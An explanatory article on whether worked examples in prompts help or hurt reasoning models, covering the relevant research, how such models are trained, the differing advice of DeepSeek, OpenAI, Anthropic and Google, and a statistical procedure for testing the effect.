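# When examples in the prompt make reasoning models worse

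## Worked examples in prompts and models trained to reason

A large language model continues a text supplied by the user, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get the model to do a particular task, the user can describe the task or put a few demonstrations in the prompt before the case to be solved. A demonstration is a question with its answer, with or without the reasoning between them. For several years demonstrations were a standard way to raise a model's accuracy. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, have put this practice in doubt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that demonstrations consistently lowered the accuracy of its reasoning model R1.

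Zero-shot prompting means asking with no demonstrations, and few-shot prompting means asking with a handful. A k-shot prompt contains k of them. Here is a small arithmetic problem as a zero-shot prompt:

> Solve the problem. Give the answer as a number.
>
> Problem: A library has 40 chairs. It lends out 12 and then buys 3 packs of 5. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Answer:

The same task as a 2-shot prompt looks like this:

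> Solve the problem. Give the answer as a number.
>
> Problem: Mia has 7 pens. She buys 2 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does she have now?
>
> Answer: 15
>
> Problem: A farmer picks 30 pears and sells 3 bags of 6. How many pears remain?
>
> Answer: 12
>
> Problem: A library has 40 chairs. It lends out 12 and then buys 3 packs of 5. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Answer:

In both cases, the model's reply is the text it generates after the last "Answer:" (43, if correct). Neither prompt changes the model's weights, the numerical values that training has set. A training demonstration, by contrast, is a worked example that developers use to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its weights with further training. A prompt example and a training demonstration may be identical text, but a model can improve after training on an example and still do worse with a similar one in its prompt.

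### Why demonstrations became standard

The terms come from work on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (weights). Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did not change the weights and instead put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew, which suggested that larger models would make better use of examples.

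A solved trivia question does not usually contain the answer to the next one, so the examples must help in some other way. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the content or format of a task is sometimes hard to convey without an example. In their illustration, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash does not specify what the table should include or how it should look, but one sample row would show both. They did not determine whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

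Models remained weak at problems that take several steps, and few-shot prompts often helped little, even in very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a chain of thought, a few sentences of intermediate reasoning, between the question and answer in each example. Eight handwritten examples of this kind were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to set a new record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models.

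The same experiments suggest that the demonstrations helped by showing the model a method, which was to work through the problem in words before committing to an answer. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave about the same accuracy as showing answers alone, so extra output was not enough by itself. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. The wording mattered less, since chains from three different writers, and a terser version by one of them, all beat the answer-only prompts by a wide margin. Only models of around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones produced fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with answer-only prompts.

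Wei and colleagues compared worked examples with a few-shot prompt whose examples gave only answers. The gains they reported therefore measure the advantage of one kind of demonstration over another, not the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt that has none. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues obtained step-by-step reasoning without any demonstrations by adding an instruction to think step by step, so the method could evidently come from somewhere other than the examples.

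### Three kinds of demonstration

Studies of few-shot prompting use "example" for very different kinds of text, and their findings vary with the kind used. The simplest kind is the answer-only demonstration, like the two in the prompt above, which shows the task and the form of the answer but not how to reach it.

A chain-of-thought demonstration adds short, human-written reasoning steps to the answer. For the problem about the pens, the answer would read: "Mia starts with 7 pens. Two boxes of 4 pens make 8 pens. 7 + 8 = 15. The answer is 15." Wei and colleagues used this style, and many benchmark prompts still do.

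The third kind contains a reasoning trace, the long chain of thought that a reasoning model produces, including its checks and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a competition problem about when the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is a whole number. The model starts with a geometric picture of right-angled triangles, then switches to calculus and reaches a short formula. It remarks that the result looks too simple, goes back over five earlier steps, and then continues to the answer, 12, which it verifies by substitution. A tidy solution follows the trace. This example comes from a set of training demonstrations whose mathematical samples average about 6,100 tokens. Three demonstrations of that length would put about 18,000 tokens before the question, compared with a few hundred for three of the short human-written kind.

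The contents of the examples limit what a result can show. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for the languages of Southeast Asia, compared zero-shot with 3-shot prompts on four types of task. The demonstrations notably lowered scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning, but improved question answering and summarisation for most models. The demonstrations for the reasoning tasks gave answers without steps, and the researchers suspect that this led the models to answer directly too, whereas a zero-shot prompt would have left them free to reason first. They did not test this by rerunning the comparison with worked steps. If they are right, the loss comes from answer-only demonstrations and is no evidence against the other two kinds. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used long traces written by R1 and also found losses. Missing reasoning steps in the examples cannot explain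 those losses, because the traces consisted almost entirely of such steps.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model that has learned to predict text. Developers can then build on it in two ways, and many models combine both to some extent.

One training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how an openly documented family of models was trained on tasks whose results a program can check. The program compares the model's answer with the known solution and gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

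DeepSeek applied a version of this on a large scale to R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. For each question the model generated 16 complete attempts, each with its own reasoning. For mathematics, a program matched the final answer against the reference answer, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

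Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive score and lowers it for the rest. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, no attempt stands out from the mean and the question gives the model nothing to learn from. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. The arithmetic here leaves that out.)

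This procedure does not grade the reasoning itself. It makes whatever text leads to correct answers more frequent, and in R1-Zero that was long text with frequent rechecking and starting over. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. It did not learn to write these responses by imitating human-written solutions, which is one reason to wonder what a short human-written chain of thought could still add.

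The label "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", though, does not fully describe how a model was trained. The prompts that trained R1-Zero contained a question without demonstrations, whereas *Tulu 3* put eight demonstrations before each GSM8K training problem and three before each problem from MATH, a harder collection, to encourage the model to write out its steps. *Tulu 3* also left little room for long traces by capping responses at 2,048 tokens, compared with at least 32,768 for R1-Zero. A model can therefore see demonstrations throughout this kind of training, and it does not necessarily become a reasoning model in the sense used here.

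The other route is distillation, in which a larger model, the teacher, writes out solutions and developers fine-tune a smaller one, the student, on them to produce a distilled model. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces, and used no reinforcement learning on them. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

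In practice, developers combine these routes. R1 went through fine-tuning on a few thousand long chains of thought, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two methods for the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The flagship models had four stages of training that included reinforcement learning, while the dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one small model of another design, were distilled from a teacher model. These smaller models first learned from the teacher's written outputs, then generated their own responses while training pulled the probabilities they gave to each token towards the teacher's. Distillation took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage method. By 2026 it was also used to make larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek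 trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into a single final model. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the model's predecessor.

Papers often say that models trained with reinforcement learning do worse with demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues introduce their study this way. But the five open models in which they measured the loss all learned to reason from another model's outputs. Two were distilled from R1 without any reinforcement learning of their own, and three are Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which belong to the distilled part of that family. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning caused the loss. To attribute it to reinforcement learning, one would want to train the same base model both ways, by reinforcement learning and by distillation,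 and test both versions on the same prompts. Until then, interpreting a claim that "RL-trained" models suffer from examples requires knowing which models were tested and how their developers trained them.

### Unnecessary, unhelpful or harmful

The exact claim also needs checking, because writers on the subject tend to switch between saying that examples are unnecessary, that they do not help, and that they do harm.

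If a model solves 80% of a test set zero-shot and that is good enough for the purpose, examples are unnecessary, even if three of them would raise the score to 85%. If the 3-shot score is also 80%, the examples do not help, and if it is 70%, they do harm. A zero-shot run is enough to show that examples are unnecessary, but showing that they do not help or that they do harm requires comparing the two scores on the same questions. Showing that they do not help also requires a precise comparison, since a small test can easily miss a difference of a few points in either direction.

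*TransMode-LLM* (2026) uses language models to predict which means of transport people choose. It tested prompts with 1 to 10 examples and compared the best setting for each model with zero-shot. The examples improved predictions considerably in most cases, but not all. From the exceptions, *TransMode-LLM* infers that highly capable reasoning models may already know enough to do without examples, and in the next sentence that too many examples may constrain their reasoning. Not needing examples is different from being harmed by them, and the fact that few-shot prompts did not always do better than zero-shot establishes neither.

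What to do with the examples in a prompt depends on whether they are unnecessary, unhelpful or harmful. Unnecessary examples can stay if they make the output easier to control. Examples that do not help use tokens and time, which matters little for two short answers but more for two long traces. Harmful examples should be removed or changed. DeepSeek claims that examples harm R1's performance, while OpenAI only advises users of its o-series reasoning models to try prompts without examples first.

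## What model developers advise about examples

Two other large developers recommend examples for reasoning models, Anthropic in its *Prompting best practices* and Google in its *Thinking prompting guide*. All four companies have built and tested the models they write about, but none supports its advice with scores for the same questions with and without examples. They contradict one another less than it first appears, because they are writing about different models and often about different uses of an example.

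### DeepSeek's warning

*DeepSeek-R1* devotes two sentences to few-shot prompting, in the list of limitations near the end. It reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance and recommends that users instead describe the problem directly and specify the output format in a zero-shot prompt. DeepSeek noticed R1's sensitivity to prompts while evaluating it, but the paper does not give the number of examples, the tasks, or the size of the loss. The claim does not cover R1-Zero or the distilled models.

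Three of the benchmarks in the evaluation appendix normally come with few-shot prompts: MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions; and CLUEWSC, which asks what a pronoun in a Chinese passage refers to. DeepSeek changed these prompts to zero-shot because "The CoT in few-shot may hurt the performance of DeepSeek-R1" (CoT is short for chain of thought). This claim is weaker than "consistently degrades", and narrower because it concerns only the chain of thought in the examples. R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, 91.8% on C-Eval and 92.8% on CLUEWSC, but there are no few-shot scores for comparison.

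The sample prompts at the end of the paper do not quite fit this account. The CLUEWSC prompt has five passages with their answers before the test question, and the C-Eval prompt has at least one solved question. The CLUEWSC prompt also asks for a one-sentence answer after the marker that closes the model's reasoning, so somebody wrote or edited it for a reasoning model. DeepSeek may have printed prompts that differ from the ones it used. Or it may have removed only the chain of thought and kept the examples, since the examples in both prompts give answers without reasoning. If so, the change is evidence against chain-of-thought examples but not against answer-only ones.

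DeepSeek certainly kept examples for one benchmark, DROP, which the results table labels "3-shot". DROP asks questions about a passage, and many of the questions require counting or subtraction. The sample prompt contains three reports on American football games, each with a question and a bare number as its answer. R1 scored 92.2 out of 100, the highest of the six models compared. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 91.6. DeepSeek gives no zero-shot score, but the three examples cannot have lowered R1's score by more than 7.8 points.

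The recommended alternative is awkward for users who need a strict layout. They would normally supply an example of it, and DeepSeek's warning against examples makes no exception for this use. DeepSeek also lists weak structured output among R1's limitations.

Guo, Yang and colleagues published the work in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A Nature Asia press release lists sensitivity to prompts among the limitations the team hoped to address in future versions. The warning is therefore about a model from January 2025 and may not hold for DeepSeek's later models, which the company has trained differently. Others have repeated it as a general rule for R1. *Get started with DeepSeek R1*, a guide from the web application host Vercel, advises developers to avoid few-shot prompting because it can degrade performance.

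### OpenAI's advice to start without examples

OpenAI's advice is much milder. Its *Reasoning best practices* covers the o-series, including o3 and o4-mini. In the version online in May 2026, OpenAI writes that reasoning models "often don't need few-shot examples to produce good results", so users should first try a prompt without them. If the output has to meet more complex requirements, a few examples of inputs and desired outputs may help. The only harm OpenAI mentions comes from examples that do not closely match the instructions. For instance, if the instructions ask for a whole number and the examples answer "15 pens", the prompt contains two conflicting requests.

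The same guide warns more strongly against instructions such as "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning". OpenAI says the models already reason internally, and that "think step by step" can sometimes hinder performance. It calls such instructions chain-of-thought prompts, a name many researchers also use for prompts with worked examples, so readers could easily mistake this for a warning about examples. OpenAI describes examples only as inputs with desired outputs, and gives no advice on whether to include the steps in between.

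The figures in the guide compare models with each other. SafetyKit, a company that reviews products for compliance, reports 88% accuracy with o1 on its hardest image classification tasks, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The guide doesn't compare prompts with and without examples, though Microsoft researchers have published such a comparison for the earlier o1-preview. It also still describes o1 as the only reasoning model that can process images, which stopped being true when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The May 2026 version therefore shows that OpenAI was still giving the advice then, but not that anyone had recently tested it.

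In July 2026, OpenAI still taught few-shot prompting in its general guide, *Prompt engineering*. The guide's sample prompt for labelling product reviews includes three labelled examples, one positive, one neutral and one negative. OpenAI recommends examples that cover a diverse range of inputs. For coding, it also recommends concrete examples of how to call the available tools, which it says improve reliability. However, it says GPT-5 needs no examples to build a web application from scratch.

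The general guide warns that reasoning models and GPT models may need different prompts. That distinction is hard to apply to GPT-5.5, the guide's default recommendation. OpenAI groups GPT-5.5 with the GPT models, yet the sample code sets its reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Someone using GPT-5.5 could reasonably follow the o-series advice and start without examples, or follow the general guide and include them.

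OpenAI gives no rule on using demonstrations with its newest models. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers ready-made prompts for writing style, task completion, coding and web design, all of which contain instructions but no worked examples. The closest advice there is to supply a visual reference for design work, because a reference can add details "that are hard to describe in words". Brown and colleagues made much the same argument for examples in 2020. The absence of a rule is not advice against demonstrations, and OpenAI may regard its general guide as enough.

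### Anthropic and Google recommend examples

Anthropic has favoured examples for years, but its wording has changed. On an older general page, still online in December 2025, Anthropic recommends three to five examples and says that more examples improve performance, especially on complex tasks. This advice does not distinguish between reasoning models and other models.

A separate Anthropic guide, online in October 2025, covered extended thinking, a setting that makes Claude write a reasoning trace before its answer. Anthropic wrote that multishot prompting, another name for few-shot prompting, "works well" with this setting. The sample prompt contains a solution for 15% of 80, with two short steps tagged as thinking, followed by a new problem, 35% of 240. Anthropic said Claude would follow a similar pattern in its own trace, but added that users might get better results by letting Claude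 think as it deems best.

In the same guide, Anthropic advised against pasting Claude's own thinking back into a user's message, since this does not improve performance and may make results worse. The advice was about debugging and does not directly cover examples, but it is the closest any of the guides comes to describing the effect of a full reasoning trace in a prompt.

As of December 2026, the current guide replaces the tagged steps with a shorter recommended format for worked examples: a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. For the percentage problem, the method could be a single line: convert the percentage to a decimal and multiply. Anthropic writes that "Multishot examples work with thinking" and that worked examples shape how Claude approaches similar problems. It doesn't explain why it dropped the tags, but it warns that some models might decline when prompted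 to write out their reasoning in this way.

This advice extends to reasoning models, because the guide names sixteen Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and thinking is always on in seven of them. In the general part of the guide, Anthropic adds that a few well-crafted examples improve accuracy and consistency, and that they should resemble the user's task and vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

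The remark about free rein no longer appears next to the advice on examples, but the idea behind it remains in the preceding item. Anthropic prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" to a handwritten step-by-step plan because, it says, Claude's reasoning is often better than what a human would prescribe. This is in tension with the advice to show a method. If Claude would have found a better method by itself, an example that steers it towards the human's method could lower its accuracy. Anthropic does not explain how to tell when that is likely.

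Readers also cannot tie Anthropic's advice on examples to a particular test. According to the guide, they should treat any technique described with a named model as measured on that model, but the passages on examples name no model.

Google makes the most direct claim about accuracy. In the August 2026 version of its guide for Gemini thinking models, it writes that combining multishot prompting with thinking can improve the accuracy of responses. It recommends several pairs of inputs and outputs that show the preferred behaviour and format. The sample prompt asks for the tallest mountain and the largest ocean, answers each with only a name, and then asks for the longest river. The model replies "Amazon River". Most reference works give the Nile, although geographers dispute the measurements. The examples may have taught the model to reply with only a name, but this is poor evidence that they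 made it more accurate.

In June 2026, Google's general guide for Gemini, *Prompt design strategies*, recommended always including few-shot examples in prompts. It said that users could remove the instructions if the examples made the task clear enough. Its main caution was that too many examples may cause the model to overfit, meaning that it follows them too closely.

The illustrations in Google's guide mostly show how to get the output the user prefers. In one, the model turns a restaurant order into a structured list. Given only instructions, it includes a zero for every item the customer did not order, but it omits those items after seeing one example that does so. In another, the model chooses the better of two explanations of how snow forms. It picks the longer one without examples and the shorter one after two examples that favour brevity. Google acknowledges that in the restaurant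 case the model had done what the first prompt asked. The examples conveyed a preference that the prompt had left out, and one more sentence of instructions might have worked as well.

### How far the advice conflicts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all suggest using examples to show a model what its output should look like, while only DeepSeek tells users to rely on a written description. The developers disagree more clearly about how examples affect accuracy on problems that require reasoning. DeepSeek reports that examples reduce it, and Google claims that they improve it. Anthropic's advice is closer to Google's, while OpenAI says only that examples are often unnecessary.

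Even here, both sides could be right, because each company is writing about its own models. Examples could make R1 less accurate and Gemini more accurate. The four companies' advice can't show whether the models differ in this way, because that would require testing them on the same questions with the same examples.

The companies may also judge results by different standards. DeepSeek made its observation while running benchmarks, most of which have a known correct answer, whereas a product guide is for people who may have their own conventions. Suppose a company uses a model to sort support requests and files refunds under "account" instead of "billing". The model cannot work this out by reasoning harder, but one example would show it. A competition mathematics problem has no such hidden convention, so an example has less to add. A developer could therefore find that examples improve accuracy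 on the first task but reduce it on the second.

The developers publish no figures to support their advice on examples, but they may have unpublished results. Anthropic, for example, refers to internal evaluations of its thinking settings without giving the scores. Without the tasks, the number of examples and the size of the effect, users cannot judge whether the advice applies to their own prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users to run tests. In its general guide, OpenAI warns that even two snapshots (fixed versions) of models in the same family can produce different results. It recommends staying on one snapshot and building a set of tests to run whenever the prompt or the model changes. Anthropic asks users to check any technique measured on one model against their own evaluations before they apply it to another.

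## How to test whether examples help or hurt

To test whether examples help or hurt, one can compare the same model's scores on the same questions with and without the examples, changing nothing else. A grader that misreads answers, a response cut off at the length limit, or chance on a small test set can easily shift a score by more than the examples do.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses which kind of example to test: answers only, short human-written steps, or full reasoning traces. Each version of the prompt is an arm, as in a medical trial.

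1. Fix the model version, the reasoning effort, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the output limit (the most tokens the model may generate). Use the same values in every arm.
2. Write a zero-shot prompt that states the task and the exact form of the answer, for instance a whole number on the last line after "Answer:". Keep this wording in all the other arms.
3. Add arms with 1, 3 and 5 fixed demonstrations, the same ones for every question. Build the larger sets by adding to the smaller ones.
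4. Add arms with 1, 3 and 5 retrieved demonstrations, picked for each question from a separate pool because they resemble it.
5. Add an arm with irrelevant text that has as many tokens as the five fixed demonstrations.
6. Run every arm on the same questions several times. Alternate between arms, so that any change on the provider's side affects them all.
7. Run the zero-shot arm a second time as a control.

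In OpenAI's API, each request can set the reasoning effort. The default may differ between models, so it is safer to set the value explicitly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop answers from varying between runs. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above one half and always incorrectly when it is below. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeat runs cannot reduce.

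The full design requires 16,000 responses (eight arms, 200 questions and ten runs), not counting the control. A smaller test with three arms is still enough to answer the main question, and it needs fewer than half as many responses. The three arms are zero-shot, three fixed demonstrations, and irrelevant text of the same length as the demonstrations.

### What each arm isolates

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
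|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations and zero-shot | The whole effect of adding these demonstrations, including the extra length |
| 1, 3 and 5 demonstrations | Whether the effect grows with the number |
| Retrieved and fixed, same number | The effect of choosing demonstrations that resemble the question |
| Irrelevant text and zero-shot | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Five fixed demonstrations and irrelevant text | The effect of what the demonstrations contain |
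| Zero-shot and its repeat | Chance alone |

Suppose accuracy is 70% zero-shot, 64% with five examples and 65% with irrelevant text. Most of the loss then probably comes from the length of the prompt, so rewriting the examples would probably help little. If accuracy stays at 70% with the irrelevant text, something in the examples themselves is causing the loss.

The irrelevant text is an imperfect control because it can also distract a model. Given an encyclopedia article about rivers, for example, the model might try to connect rivers to the problem. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) used two other fillers made from the demonstrations. One replaced every word with "XXX", and the other shuffled the words, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the reasoning. If two different fillers give similar scores, length is the more likely explanation.

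A fixed set of examples is also only one of many that could have been written. If three demonstrations lower accuracy, the problem may be with those three rather than with examples in general. Repeating the 3-shot arm with two or three other sets shows how much the result depends on which examples are used.

Comparing the two zero-shot arms is a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test to check its measurements. If the two zero-shot arms differ by 5 points, a 5-point gap between zero-shot and 3-shot could also be noise. The method the paper adapts also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. A very low output limit would work as one here. If the test can't detect the damage from that limit, it is unlikely to detect a subtler effect of examples.

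### Faults that imitate an effect

A zero-shot prompt that never states the answer format puts the model at a disadvantage unrelated to reasoning, because only the prompts with examples show where the answer should go.

Even with a clear instruction, the grader may fail to extract a correct answer. In the problem about the library's chairs, a model might put the correct answer, 43, in a box and add that this is 3 more than the original 40. A grader that takes the last number in the response would extract 40 and mark the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that this fault in a common grader made zero-shot prompts look worse than they were. The remedy is to accept equivalent forms of an answer and to read a sample of the responses marked wrong in each arm.

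An output limit that cuts off reasoning causes the opposite error, making examples look harmful. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that lower output limits reduced accuracy and that responses close to the limit were almost always wrong. Long examples make cutoffs more likely when the prompt and response share a token limit. If that limit is 32,768 tokens, three example reasoning traces of 6,100 tokens each leave fewer than 15,000 for the response. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B averages about 18,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem. Many of its responses would therefore stop before reaching an answer, and its score would fall even if the examples had no effect on its reasoning.

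Most APIs report why each response ended. If the output limit cut off more responses in one arm than in another, the tester should raise the limit and rerun the whole comparison. Dropping the unfinished responses instead would bias the results, because they tend to belong to the hardest questions, so the arm that lost more of them would be left with an easier test.

Test questions can also leak into the demonstrations, which makes examples look helpful. Cheng and colleagues took the usual precaution of retrieving demonstrations from the training portion of each dataset. But because retrieval looks for the closest match, if the pool contains a reworded copy of a test question, retrieval will probably find it and give the model the answer. Searching for shared phrases catches exact copies, but someone has to read the closest pairs to catch reworded ones. Problems that have the same structure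 as a test question but different numbers are harder to judge. They belong in the pool if the model's real users would have such close matches available, but should be removed if the aim is to measure unaided problem solving.

Differences in hardware and software can distort the comparison if the prompts with and without examples are run on different systems. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points. Changing only the evaluation software changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. A published zero-shot score is therefore a poor baseline for someone's own few-shot run.

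### How large a difference has to be

On a test of 30 questions, such as one year's AIME, each question is worth 3.3 points. The standard error describes how far a measured score typically lies from the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a single run with accuracy p on n questions it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 32% to 68%.

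This formula fails near the top of the scale, where many reasoning models now score. For 30 correct answers out of 30, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. For a single score, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which statistical packages include. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the simple formula contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

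Real scores vary about as much as we would expect from the arithmetic. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run, with the largest variation on the smallest test sets. They recommend at least ten runs for a test like AIME. Averages over several runs also vary. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports three averages for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024: 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5%. Each average covered eight runs, and only the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) differed.

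#### Comparing the same questions

Both prompts face the same questions, and a comparison that uses this fact is more sensitive. Suppose a model answers 200 questions once with each prompt:

| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 118 | 22 |
| Wrong without examples | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy is 70% without examples and 64% with them, a drop of 6 points. The 168 questions with the same outcome under both prompts give no information about which prompt is better, so everything depends on the other 32. If the examples made no difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 32 tosses would split 22 to 10 or more unevenly:

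p = 2 × Σ C(32, i) / 2³², summed over i from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.050

Here C(32, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 32. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty, which is suggestive but weak evidence for a general rule about examples.

An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, would give a p-value of about 0.20 and miss the effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts on the same documents, calls such a test invalid as well as less powerful. The usual approximation to McNemar's test gives 0.034 here, which is too low. The tester should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

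The exact version is safest when few answers change. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, the median comparison had only 18 changed answers. With five changes, even a 5-to-0 split gives p = 0.06. A single run of 30 questions therefore needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05, which means a 20-point drop in accuracy.

#### How many questions the test needs

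Let d be the share of questions whose outcome changes and δ the drop one wants to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula that amounts to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size δ. In the example, 32 of 200 answers changed, so d = 0.16. Detecting a 3-point drop at that rate takes about 1,390 questions, and detecting a 6-point drop takes about 340. With 200 questions, the chance of detecting a real 6-point drop is only a little better than even. Kotawala's simulations suggest adding a small margin, since the exact test detected real differences about 76% of the time, not the 80% the formula predicts.

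You need far fewer questions if the two prompts rarely disagree. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), some pairs of conditions differed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. At a 5% disagreement rate, about 430 questions would be enough to detect a 3-point drop. You can estimate this rate, d, with a short pilot run.

Sample-size calculators can mislead here because many are designed for two separate groups. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% accuracy requires 1,028 questions, but three common formulas or tools give 515 if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way.

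#### What repeat runs can do

Some of the 32 changes in the example might also have appeared if the model had answered the zero-shot prompt twice. Running each question several times with both prompts reduces this noise. If the model gets a question right in 7 of 10 runs without examples and 4 of 10 with them, the difference for that question is −0.3. The tester averages these differences over all the questions and calculates the standard error from their spread.

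By Miller's formulas, with plausible assumptions about difficulty, doing ten runs instead of one on 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond) reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the 198 questions are themselves a sample. Miller assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of question scores. The correlation may well be higher when the same model is tested with two prompts, which would make smaller differences detectable.

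Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that, across many pairs of models, variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation between questions. On a 164-question programming test, a difference had to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing and averaging together reduced the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

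However, ten runs of 30 questions give less information than one run of 300 different questions, because the ten answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. Counting them separately makes the result look too certain. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) avoids a similar mistake by bootstrapping, which here means repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their answers. The spread of the resampled averages gives the confidence interval. Questions that share a passage also need to be treated as a group. On DROP, the reading test DeepSeek used, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

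#### Several arms, and claims of no effect

With six demonstration arms, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 26% if the comparisons were independent. Holm's correction limits this risk by requiring the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. The drop in the worked example would not be significant after this correction, even if it had the smallest of the six p-values. Detecting a 3-point drop at the 0.0083 level takes about 2,100 questions instead of 1,390. A single main comparison named in advance, such as three fixed demonstrations against zero-shot, does not need the correction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library for paired tests, repeat runs and corrections of this kind.

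To claim that examples have no effect, the tester must first decide what difference is too small to matter. If that margin is 3 points, the whole 90% interval for the difference has to lie between −3 and +3. If scores are identical with and without examples but 16% of answers switch between right and wrong, a test with 200 questions gives an interval of about −4.7 to +4.7, which is inconclusive. With 1,390 questions, the interval is about ±1.8, which supports the claim.

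Published studies often report only two accuracies, without results for individual questions. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For a single run on 198 questions with accuracy near 70%, that is about 3.3 points, so a difference of less than 6 or 7 points could easily be chance. The rule comes from comparisons between models and may be too cautious for comparing two prompts on the same model.

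### What to record besides accuracy

The number of reasoning tokens shows whether the examples changed how long the model works on a problem. A large change in length can reveal an effect that a small accuracy test misses. Average length is hard to interpret, though, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they finished well within the token limit. Hard questions probably cause both. Comparing lengths on the same questions, with and without the examples, removes much of this problem.

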